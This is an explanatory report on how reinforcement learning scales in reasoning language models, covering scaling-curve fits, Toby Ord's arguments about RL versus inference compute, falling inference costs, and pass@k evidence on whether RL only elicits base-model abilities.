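Several research groups returned to the simpler straight-line formula in 2026. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explained that most RL runs end before the curve flattens, which is too early to estimate the ceiling reliably. They therefore replaced the sigmoid with a local approximation, the log-linear formula, which gives a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as in the o1 charts.

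Meta described its own model with the same kind of relationship in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both grew log-linearly with RL compute, and that accuracy on a separate set of problems also rose smoothly. This is useful evidence that a leading developer could keep a large RL run stable. It is weaker evidence about future models, because Meta reported results for only one model and made no public prediction that others could check against a later run.

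Cheng, Huang and colleagues carried out such a check in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-14B, an open base model from Alibaba, in two separate runs. One used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both the sigmoid and the log-linear formula to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. They measured progress on three mathematics tests, a programming test and a planning test.

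Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear formula's straight line, while the run with added programming problems flattened and the formula increasingly overestimated its scores. In both runs, predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the original compute, but predictions for programming and planning were less reliable. The average over all five tests was easier to predict than most individual tests, so forecasters should be wary of drawing conclusions from a single benchmark.

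The fitted ceilings were much less dependable than the predictions. For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid's ceiling on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. For the run with programming problems, the same scores on the programming test LiveCodeBench gave a ceiling of 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. They warn against treating these ceilings as limits on what the model could eventually achieve.

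In their data, most of the log-linear slopes were also 35% to 45% steeper against training steps than against GPU-hours, because attempts grew longer during training and later steps used more compute. Meta measured Muse Spark's RL compute in steps, so that model's slope may not be a good estimate of how much extra compute improves performance. The gap between the two slopes could differ in size or even direction for Muse Spark, because Meta penalized long thinking and the model's reasoning on some tests became shorter partway through training.

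Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why both formulas work over short ranges. In their simplified model, RL makes some problem-solving strategies more likely and others less likely. Both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate the resulting improvement, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the range covered. Because the model assumes a single training problem and a fixed ability to carry out each strategy, it is better at explaining a curve's shape than at predicting its values. It suggests that even a very good fit over a short range doesn't make a forecast over a long range reliable.

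### What the curves can tell us about several generations of models

Most of the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were about much larger increases in compute than anyone has tested in public. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to twice the compute for the smaller model and 2.8 times for Scout, and Cheng and colleagues to about twice. The increase Amodei described, from $1 million to $1 billion, is a thousandfold.

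If ScaleRL's standard curve held, the model would make 97% of its total gain by 16,000 GPU-hours, and a thousand times more compute would add less than 2 percentage points. But rather than extend the same run, a developer would use a larger model, longer attempts and new problems. The first two of these raised the performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

Some research does address what happens when the base model changes. Tan and colleagues trained models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted a formula to the error rate, the share of problems that a model gets wrong:

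log(error rate) = E − k × log(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error rate by the same proportion. If k were 0.1, an error rate of 50% would fall to about 40% and then to 32%. Larger models had higher values of k, and the values for models up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. However, the advantage of size levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. The results come from training on mathematics, which brought little improvement in other subjects.

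Shen and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining. They used chess because small models can learn it with little compute and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of different sizes on human games, gave them supervised training on worked examples, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found the same pattern in mathematics when they started RL from different points in the pretraining of a language model with 1 billion parameters.

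This suggests that a better base model improves both the level and the slope of the RL curve, and that developers should expand pretraining and RL together. In Shen and colleagues' projections, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter chess model to 28% for one with 680 million parameters. These percentages probably don't carry over to leading language models, since the projections stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, about 3,000 times less than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

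Developers can change the base model partway through an RL programme. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports log-linear improvement over thousands of RL steps, but along the way the company raised the limit on the length of an attempt in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. It also switched to a better base model when one became available, training that model on about a million successful solutions from the earlier RL and continuing from there. It used the same procedure to recover after a run collapsed.

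Each of these changes could have moved the model to a new S-curve with a higher ceiling. A series of such curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, can look like one straight line. Microsoft AI's results show that a developer can sustain progress this way, but not how much of the improvement came from RL compute.

In May 2025, Josh You forecast in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL compute could grow only about fourfold a year. The log-linear formula gives a rough estimate of that slowdown. Tenfold growth every three to five months means 2.4 to 4 tenfold increases a year, while fourfold growth means only 0.6. If the slope stayed the same, the yearly gain from RL compute would fall to between a quarter and a seventh of what it had been.

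The ECI showed no such slowdown in the first half of 2026. Better models, problems and methods may have made up the difference. To test that, a forecaster would need to know how quickly developers raise the ceiling and the slope from one model to the next, which no published scaling law covers for leading models.

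## How much of the gain came from longer thinking

RL can raise a model's score by improving each step of its reasoning, or by teaching it to use many more steps well. The difference matters to forecasters because extra steps add to the cost of every answer.

In three essays from September and October 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the improvement in reasoning models had come from longer thinking, and that RL on its own gave poor returns on compute. He was partly answering critics of his earlier writing. By his account, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, held that RL makes models much better even with the same number of tokens, while Josh You held that the growth in tokens would happen only once and that later gains would come from more RL.

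### From the o1 charts to a millionfold increase

Ord's main argument starts from the slopes of the two lines in the o1 announcement. A hundred times more inference compute raised o1's AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. A hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

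RL increase = (inference increase)²

Ten times as much RL is then equivalent to about three times as much inference, and 10,000 times as much RL to 100 times as much inference. Without the rounding, matching 100 times as much inference would take about 4,300 times as much RL.

He looked for the same slopes elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, also went from about 20% to 80% on an AIME-style test with a hundredfold increase in tokens, and several OpenAI models showed a similar slope on ARC-AGI. For RL he had one more curve, from the launch of o3, on which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points per increase. OpenAI's charts also show o3 matching o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, which is the reduction expected under his rule from ten times as much RL. GPT-5 likewise matched o3 on SWE-bench Verified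 and GPQA Diamond with about a third of the tokens. That fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, and OpenAI has not said whether it did.

Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two studies from before reasoning models, one by Andy Jones and one by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, estimated that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring 1,000 gives a million, so matching the improvement from one GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute.

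Ord thought that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold from a tiny base, while at most doubling the total cost of training. He considered another millionfold increase out of the question, because xAI would have to replace each chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of the same size, and use five years of the world's electricity. He therefore expected cheap RL scaling to end after perhaps one more jump, after which further gains would have to come mostly from longer thinking.

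### What the first reasoning model gained at equal length

In an essay of 3 October 2025, Ord tried to separate the two sources of improvement. He used Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several token budgets and for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. When plotted against token count on a logarithmic axis, the newer model's scores lie close to a straight line, and the older model's score falls slightly below it. The vertical gap is the newer model's gain at the same length, and the rise along the line is its gain from writing more, up to about 30 times as many tokens.

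| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed about half the gain to RL and half to longer thinking. They credited RL with everything the newer model gained with its thinking mode off, but they acknowledged that even then it wrote about twice as much as the older model. On MATH level 5, the score rose 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in length, or almost 6 points per doubling, so the extra length could account for as much as the whole gain Ord found at equal length. Ord's method handles this problem better because it compares the models at equal length.

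The careers organisation 80,000 Hours based a forecast on this kind of split. It attributed more than two-thirds of the gain to longer thinking and argued that such gains would be largely a one-off. There were enough chips to go from no thinking time to one minute, it reasoned, but not to give models 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. However, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, ten times more thinking per question would become possible in about 18 months if the number of questions stayed the same, but that number has been changing.

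The split also does not show that the older model could have gained those 28 points by writing 30 times as much. A LessWrong reader of Ord's main essay pointed out that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. Grok 4 had probably had at least 10,000 times more RL than some earlier version of itself. If Ord's conversion rule held everywhere, that earlier version should have matched Grok 4 when given 100 times the inference compute, but the reader doubted this.

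Ord agreed that RL makes long chains of thought useful, and said most of its benefit came from this. But he argued that the developer has to pay for the RL and then pay again for the longer answers. On this reading, little is left to dispute about the first reasoning models. RL may have caused nearly all of their gain, but most of that gain appeared only when users paid for more tokens.

Longer thinking may explain less of the gain in later models. By Ord's own comparison, o3 matched o1 with a third of the tokens, so at equal length it should have scored about 15 points higher on a test like AIME. That is several times the 4 points in the table. Some of the difference may come from other changes between o1 and o3, but the comparison suggests that later rounds of RL did more than lengthen answers.

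### How much a reward can teach

Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), explained why RL scales poorly by comparing how much information a model receives in each kind of training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (AIGI, 2025) gives the calculation.

In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Once the model has learned how common each token is, it has about 11 bits left to learn from the next one. When pretraining is well under way, the model can predict the next token fairly well from context, and only about 3 bits remain. As a rough check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 had 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That also comes to about 3 bits per token.

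In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns anything. If p is the chance of success, the reward carries

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An attempt graded only as pass or fail provides at most 1 bit of information, when the chance of success is 50%. It provides 0.47 bits when the chance is 10% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. The first reasoning models used about 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, or one 30,000th of what pretraining gives. An agent that writes a million tokens per task gets at most a millionth of a bit per token, or one three-millionth of what pretraining gives. Measuring per unit of compute instead of per token changes these ratios little, because generating a token adds only about a third to the compute needed to train on it.

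The arithmetic is correct, but DeepSeek's results show that it is a poor guide to test scores. Over R1-Zero's roughly five million attempts, the reward for correct answers could supply at most about 5 million bits, less than a megabyte. V3's pretraining supplied about 44 trillion bits at 3 per token, roughly 8 million times as many. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold during reinforcement learning. A bit about which way of working succeeds can be far more useful to a model than a bit about the wording of a web page.

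AIGI's essay makes a similar concession. It describes the bits as an upper limit on what a model can learn, notes that some information is more valuable than other information, and allows that rewards for partial success might carry more information. Ord's best guess was that the limited information from RL would still let models improve greatly on the tasks developers trained them for, but much less on other tasks.

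Another LessWrong reader pointed out that this argument doesn't explain the slopes. If RL needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to deliver the same information, its whole curve shifts sideways on a logarithmic axis, but the slope stays the same. The slope flattens only if RL's efficiency keeps falling as training goes on.

Ord accepted the correction and worked out one way this could happen. In DeepSeek's run, attempts grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length. Ord was not certain of this, but it explains the shallow slope better than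 the bit count does. If it is right, developers could make the slope steeper by limiting how long attempts become.

### How firm the million is

The millionfold figure comes from multiplying two exponents, so small changes in the assumptions have large effects:

RL compute needed = 10^(r × i)

Here r is the number of tenfold increases in RL that match one tenfold increase in inference, and i is the number of tenfold increases in inference that match one GPT generation. Ord uses r = 2 and i = 3.

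| Assumption | r | i | RL compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's values | 2 | 3 | 1,000,000 times |
| Slopes as read from the o1 charts, without rounding | 1.82 | 3 | about 280,000 times |
| A GPT generation is worth 100 times more inference | 2 | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Better methods double the slope for RL | 1 | 3 | 1,000 times |

The missing axis labels on the o1 charts are the least serious problem, because the slopes do not depend on the absolute amounts of compute. OpenAI added relative numbers in a later version, which Ord's November 2025 revision reproduces, and these confirm the hundredfold range.

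A more serious problem is that both of Ord's RL curves come from one company and from versions of one exam. The gains shown in the two o1 charts may also overlap. If o1's chains of thought grew during training, as DeepSeek's did, then the rise from 33% to 66% already includes some benefit from longer thinking. RL's slope at equal length would then be even shallower, which supports Ord's case, but the two slopes would not be separate sources of improvement.

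The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, points out that the ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the advantage may not hold at OpenAI's scale. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and methods have probably improved since.

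The exchange rate between inference and pretraining is the weakest part of Ord's argument. Jones derived his estimate of it from board games, and Ord calls the combined result "an educated guess". The LessWrong reader who corrected the information argument expected RL to need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. On that reader's guess, matching 100 times more pretraining takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL. If RL compute grew fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase would take five years, and the millionfold increase implied by Ord's figures would take ten. Ord's conclusion that RL scales worse than inference on this kind of test is reasonably well supported, but his claim that it could never deliver even one more GPT-sized step is not.

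### The falling cost of a given score

On LessWrong, Ord argued that cost would limit how far developers could lengthen chains of thought. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI. If a GPT-sized improvement needs 1,000 times more inference, the same use would cost them $1,000 a day, and he thought ordinary users would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future. A reader replied that longer thinking lets models do longer and more valuable tasks, for which people will pay more. Ord agreed that this might be true for work such as programming, but doubted that prices could rise a hundredfold.

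The burden also depends on how quickly inference becomes cheaper. Ord assumed that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a thousandfold increase in inference at constant cost would take about six years. Epoch AI accepted that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, but estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. New chips and better software make each token cheaper. Developers also train small models to imitate a large model's long chains of thought, and models in general to reason more concisely.

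In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this more systematically by multiplying the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on an AIME-style test. They estimated a 4.7-fold fall on SWE-bench Verified, but had so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall. After removing the effects of cheaper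 chips and stronger competition, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. This matches the rate Ord had assumed.

The newest estimate is higher. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that prices had fallen an average of 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this is about four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing. Prices can fall much faster in single cases. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond went from $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model of the o3 family in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna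 in mid-2026, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell fastest for the highest scores, with falls on GPQA Diamond of 31-fold a year for the top group and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

These rates cannot simply replace Ord's threefold figure. Part of the fall comes from newer models being better at the task and needing fewer tokens, so the rates already include some of the progress a forecaster wants to explain. Epoch AI also considers small models trained to imitate large ones more brittle in general use, so benchmarks may overstate their ability.

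Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Matching the previous year's best score, however, became much cheaper. These trends support Ord's claim that developers were improving performance by spending more on inference, but not the idea that each advance stays expensive.

They also estimated how much progress slows if spending per test stays constant. The improvement in scores slows by about half on GPQA Diamond, but only slightly on the AIME-style test and SWE-bench Verified. One explanation they offer is that mathematics and software gained more from RL, which does not directly raise the cost of an answer.

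This need not contradict Ord's table, where longer thinking accounts for 92% of the gain on almost the same mathematics test, because the two analyses hold different things constant. Ord compared two models at the same number of tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over 19 months at the same price. If tokens become cheaper, a model can think much longer for the same money. Longer thinking may therefore have produced much of the progress in mathematics without becoming unaffordable.

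### Longer thinking or larger tasks

Token counts can also rise because models take on larger tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposed measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. A task that takes a person twice as long might naturally take a model about twice as many tokens, which would leave the fraction roughly unchanged. He counts a gain as coming from inference scaling only if the fraction rises. He suspected that most progress in 2025 did not come from inference scaling, although some did, probably including the methods behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

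Ord had studied the same question using an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon. He wrote that if hourly costs were rising, METR's trend would be like Formula 1, showing what is possible rather than what is practical. Using a METR chart, he identified the budget at which each model's horizon stopped improving, and he found signs that hourly costs were rising.

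According to a later LessWrong analysis of METR's data, Ord's method greatly overstates the cost. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those tasks too. GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. Successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon cost around 3% of what a person would, and the percentage did not rise from one model to the next. Excluding every run that cost more than 1/32 of the human price barely changed the trend, and the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

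That analysis probably makes models look somewhat too cheap, because at any given length they tend to succeed on the tasks that need the fewest tokens. The bias affects the 3% more than it affects the trend. Ord has not defended his estimate strongly. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he said METR's limited data had given him only weak evidence of a noisy trend. He also agreed with Greenblatt that the METR chart does not show the best a model could do on a small budget, because it cuts off runs planned for a larger one.

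The answer therefore depends on the kind of test. GPQA questions have not become larger, so the rising cost of the best GPQA scores is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. On METR's software tasks, models seem to have used most of the extra tokens to do larger jobs.

### How Ord's forecasts have fared

Ord's October 2025 essay allowed for one more jump in reasoning ability from 10 times more RL. A month later, the revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, raised this to "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. Ord also softened the last line, which had said that AI developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, to say that they may be losing it. He had already conceded on LessWrong that the original sounded stronger than he intended.

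Ord never defined a jump. If he meant a gain like the one from o1 to o3, which was 4.4 points on the ECI, then progress had exceeded two jumps by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points above GPT-5. Epoch AI's trend also shows no slowdown after GPT-5. But Ord's forecast was about what RL could add, so these results refute it only if RL compute drove the progress, and the published figures do not show that it did. Ord told his LessWrong critics that he did expect progress to slow, but that his main claim was only that growth in compute would contribute less to it.

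Ord's forecast that cheap RL scaling would end is almost simple arithmetic, since at Grok 4's level another tenfold increase in RL would multiply training costs by 5.5. But expensive RL can still be a better buy than more inference. By Ord's rule, ten times more RL is worth three times more inference. If T is the cost of training a model and S is the cost of serving it to users, the extra RL costs 4.5 × T and the extra inference costs 2 × S, so RL is cheaper when S is more than 2.25 times T. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on serving their models than on training them, so a popular model could easily pass that threshold.

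Ord's forecast that further gains would need far more tokens has mixed support so far. Until November 2025, the best scores became more expensive to reach. But in the FrontierMath comparison, a later model matched an earlier model's score with an eighth of the tokens, and METR's data show no rise in cost relative to human labour. The most direct test of the forecast would be how many tokens the best models of late 2026 need for their best scores, which neither result measures.

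In February 2026, Ord put dates on his forecast, which makes it easier to check. In a thread with Tremlett, he said he expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a training run of that size. No slowdown had appeared in the ECI by mid-2026, though he had said it might not be large. He also warned that time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, and that a benchmark that ignores cost would not show this spending.

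Despite his doubts about compute, Ord is not confident that powerful AI is far away. His 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median date of 2038 for AI capable of doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

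## Whether reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model can do

Ord forecast what further RL would cost. The elicitation claim, that RL only makes a model use abilities its base model already has, implies a limit that more spending on RL cannot remove. If it is right, lasting progress has to come from better base models.

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models they were trained from solved more of the problems.

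### The April 2025 experiments

Most of the mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, and one used Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Other groups had already trained versions of these models with RL, so Yue and colleagues could compare each base model with its RL-trained version. They also tested programming and problems with images, where the starting models had received some training after pretraining. The largest k was 128 on most of the easier tests and 1,024 on AIME.

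The pattern was the same in all three fields. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the number solved fell from 23 for the base model to 20 after RL training, and the base model had already solved all but one of those 20.

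Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts) came later, so a short run lost almost no coverage. Three of the six RL algorithms compared left coverage on these problems slightly above the base model's.

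To test whether RL had produced new lines of reasoning, the paper measured how probable the RL-trained model's solutions were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's own most likely solutions. The test covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the counts of solved problems.

They concluded that "current training does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns" and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They argue that a language model has far too many possible responses to search blindly, so it explores by sampling from what pretraining has made likely, and RL can only reward strategies that appear in those samples. Training on a stronger model's solutions avoids this problem, and it raised coverage in their tests.

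Yue and colleagues limited the conclusion to current methods, which they said "have not fully realized the potential of reinforcement learning". They left open whether a model trained with more RL could eventually overtake the base model. They suggested better exploration, and training in which a model acts over many turns and learns from the results.

### How a model can become more accurate and solve fewer problems

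Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves 70 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 30. Pass@k is then 1 − 0.95^k for the base model and 0.7 × (1 − 0.1^k) for the RL-trained model.

| k | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 16 | 56% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

The base model overtakes the RL-trained model when each gets 24 attempts per question. The RL-trained model is far better for someone who asks each question once, and the base model is better only for someone who can make dozens of attempts and tell which one is right.

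Coverage can also rise without any new ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance becomes almost 100%, although the base model could already solve the problem. Pass@k therefore can't establish whether RL creates abilities, because it only measures which problems a model solves within a given number of attempts, and the result depends heavily on that number. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They chose values of k that were practical to run.

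*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. With some randomness in its token choices, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time on one attempt, and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from short RL runs to better answer formatting, and finds that longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning.

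Formatting probably inflated some of the gains in the April 2025 experiments too. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples to imitate, and noted that the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses as a result. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 34.5% to 74.4% on MATH500 in only 150 training steps, and it is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics so quickly.

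### Lucky guesses

The base model's success at large k may also be partly luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems themselves. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for 5 of 6 problems, and from the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. This suggests the base model wasn't only guessing, though six problems is a very small sample.

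Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it with RL on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. Wen and colleagues then counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. A small DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers inspected some of the doubtful cases.

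By the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the solutions. On two easier sets, MATH500 and AMC23, the base model solved nearly every problem with enough attempts, and RL made little difference. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement, perhaps because DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers.

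A reward for correct answers can also improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.44. The advantage formula used for DeepSeek-R1 then gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.5 and flawed ones about −0.4. RL therefore makes sound reasoning more common, as long as that reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

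This process can stop too early. After about 400 steps, DAPO's model answered most of its training problems correctly nearly every time, but typically only about 70% of those correct answers had sound reasoning. The model no longer learns from such problems, so the flaws in its reasoning remain. Using a language model to judge the reasoning also weakens the study, because it can miss errors or favor the style of RL-trained models.

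Programming is a better test because guessing won't pass a full set of software tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved more problems than its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. A second RL-trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead of its starting model. But Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for DeepCoder-14B, which also started from a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The kind of starting model therefore can't explain the disagreement, but its size, the training problems or the RL method might.

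### Where coverage grew

Another reply to Yue and colleagues was that the RL runs they studied had been too short. *ProRL*, a May 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reported broader coverage after longer training. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier runs had covered only one field and ended before the models could explore properly. *ProRL* also reported new patterns of reasoning, along with some losses in pass@k. The gains came mainly on tasks where the base model had mostly failed.

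Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026. They sampled 1,024 responses per problem from Qwen3-14B before and after the RL runs on mathematics alone and on mathematics plus programming.

| Test | pass@1, base | pass@1, mathematics RL | pass@1024, base | pass@1024, mathematics RL | pass@1024, mathematics and programming RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
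| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

They also trained a Google model, Gemma-3-12B, on the mathematics problems. Across both models, pass@1024 fell in seven of nine comparisons on mathematics tests. It rose in every comparison on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets.

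The AIME results are less informative than they look because each exam has only 30 problems. The drop from 90.0% to 83.3% is two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On the 2025 exam, mathematics RL gained two problems, one of them with a single correct response. Cheng and colleagues tested both changes and found that chance could easily explain them. GPQA is also a poor test of coverage because each question has four options, so 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time.

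BoxNet is better evidence, because a correct response has to be a complete working plan. On one puzzle, the Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 after it. Its earlier success rate was therefore very probably below 0.3%, so RL raised it about 250-fold or more. Gemma's overall accuracy on a single attempt nevertheless fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, while its coverage rose from 16% to 30%. It solved 14 new puzzles but became less reliable on the 16 it could already solve.

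*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also found mixed results. Ordinary RL raised pass@256 in some cases and lowered it in others, with an average slightly below the base model's. The paper proposes choosing training problems near the limit of what the model can solve, so that it can learn to solve some that it couldn't before.

### Choosing among strategies

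Cheng and colleagues explain the losses and the gains in the same way. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that earned rewards in training more likely, including on new problems that resemble the training ones. This helps only when those strategies suit the new problem.

Suppose a base model chooses strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only C solves a particular problem. If B and C did best on similar training problems, then in the limiting case RL removes A and keeps the other two in their old proportions, so C's share rises from 10% to 25%. If A and B did best instead, C disappears, and the trained model never solves the problem.

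Results at large k depend mostly on problems that a model solves very rarely. With 1,024 attempts, raising the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1% greatly increases coverage, while raising it from 20% to 90% has no effect. Pass@1 and pass@1024 can therefore move in opposite directions.

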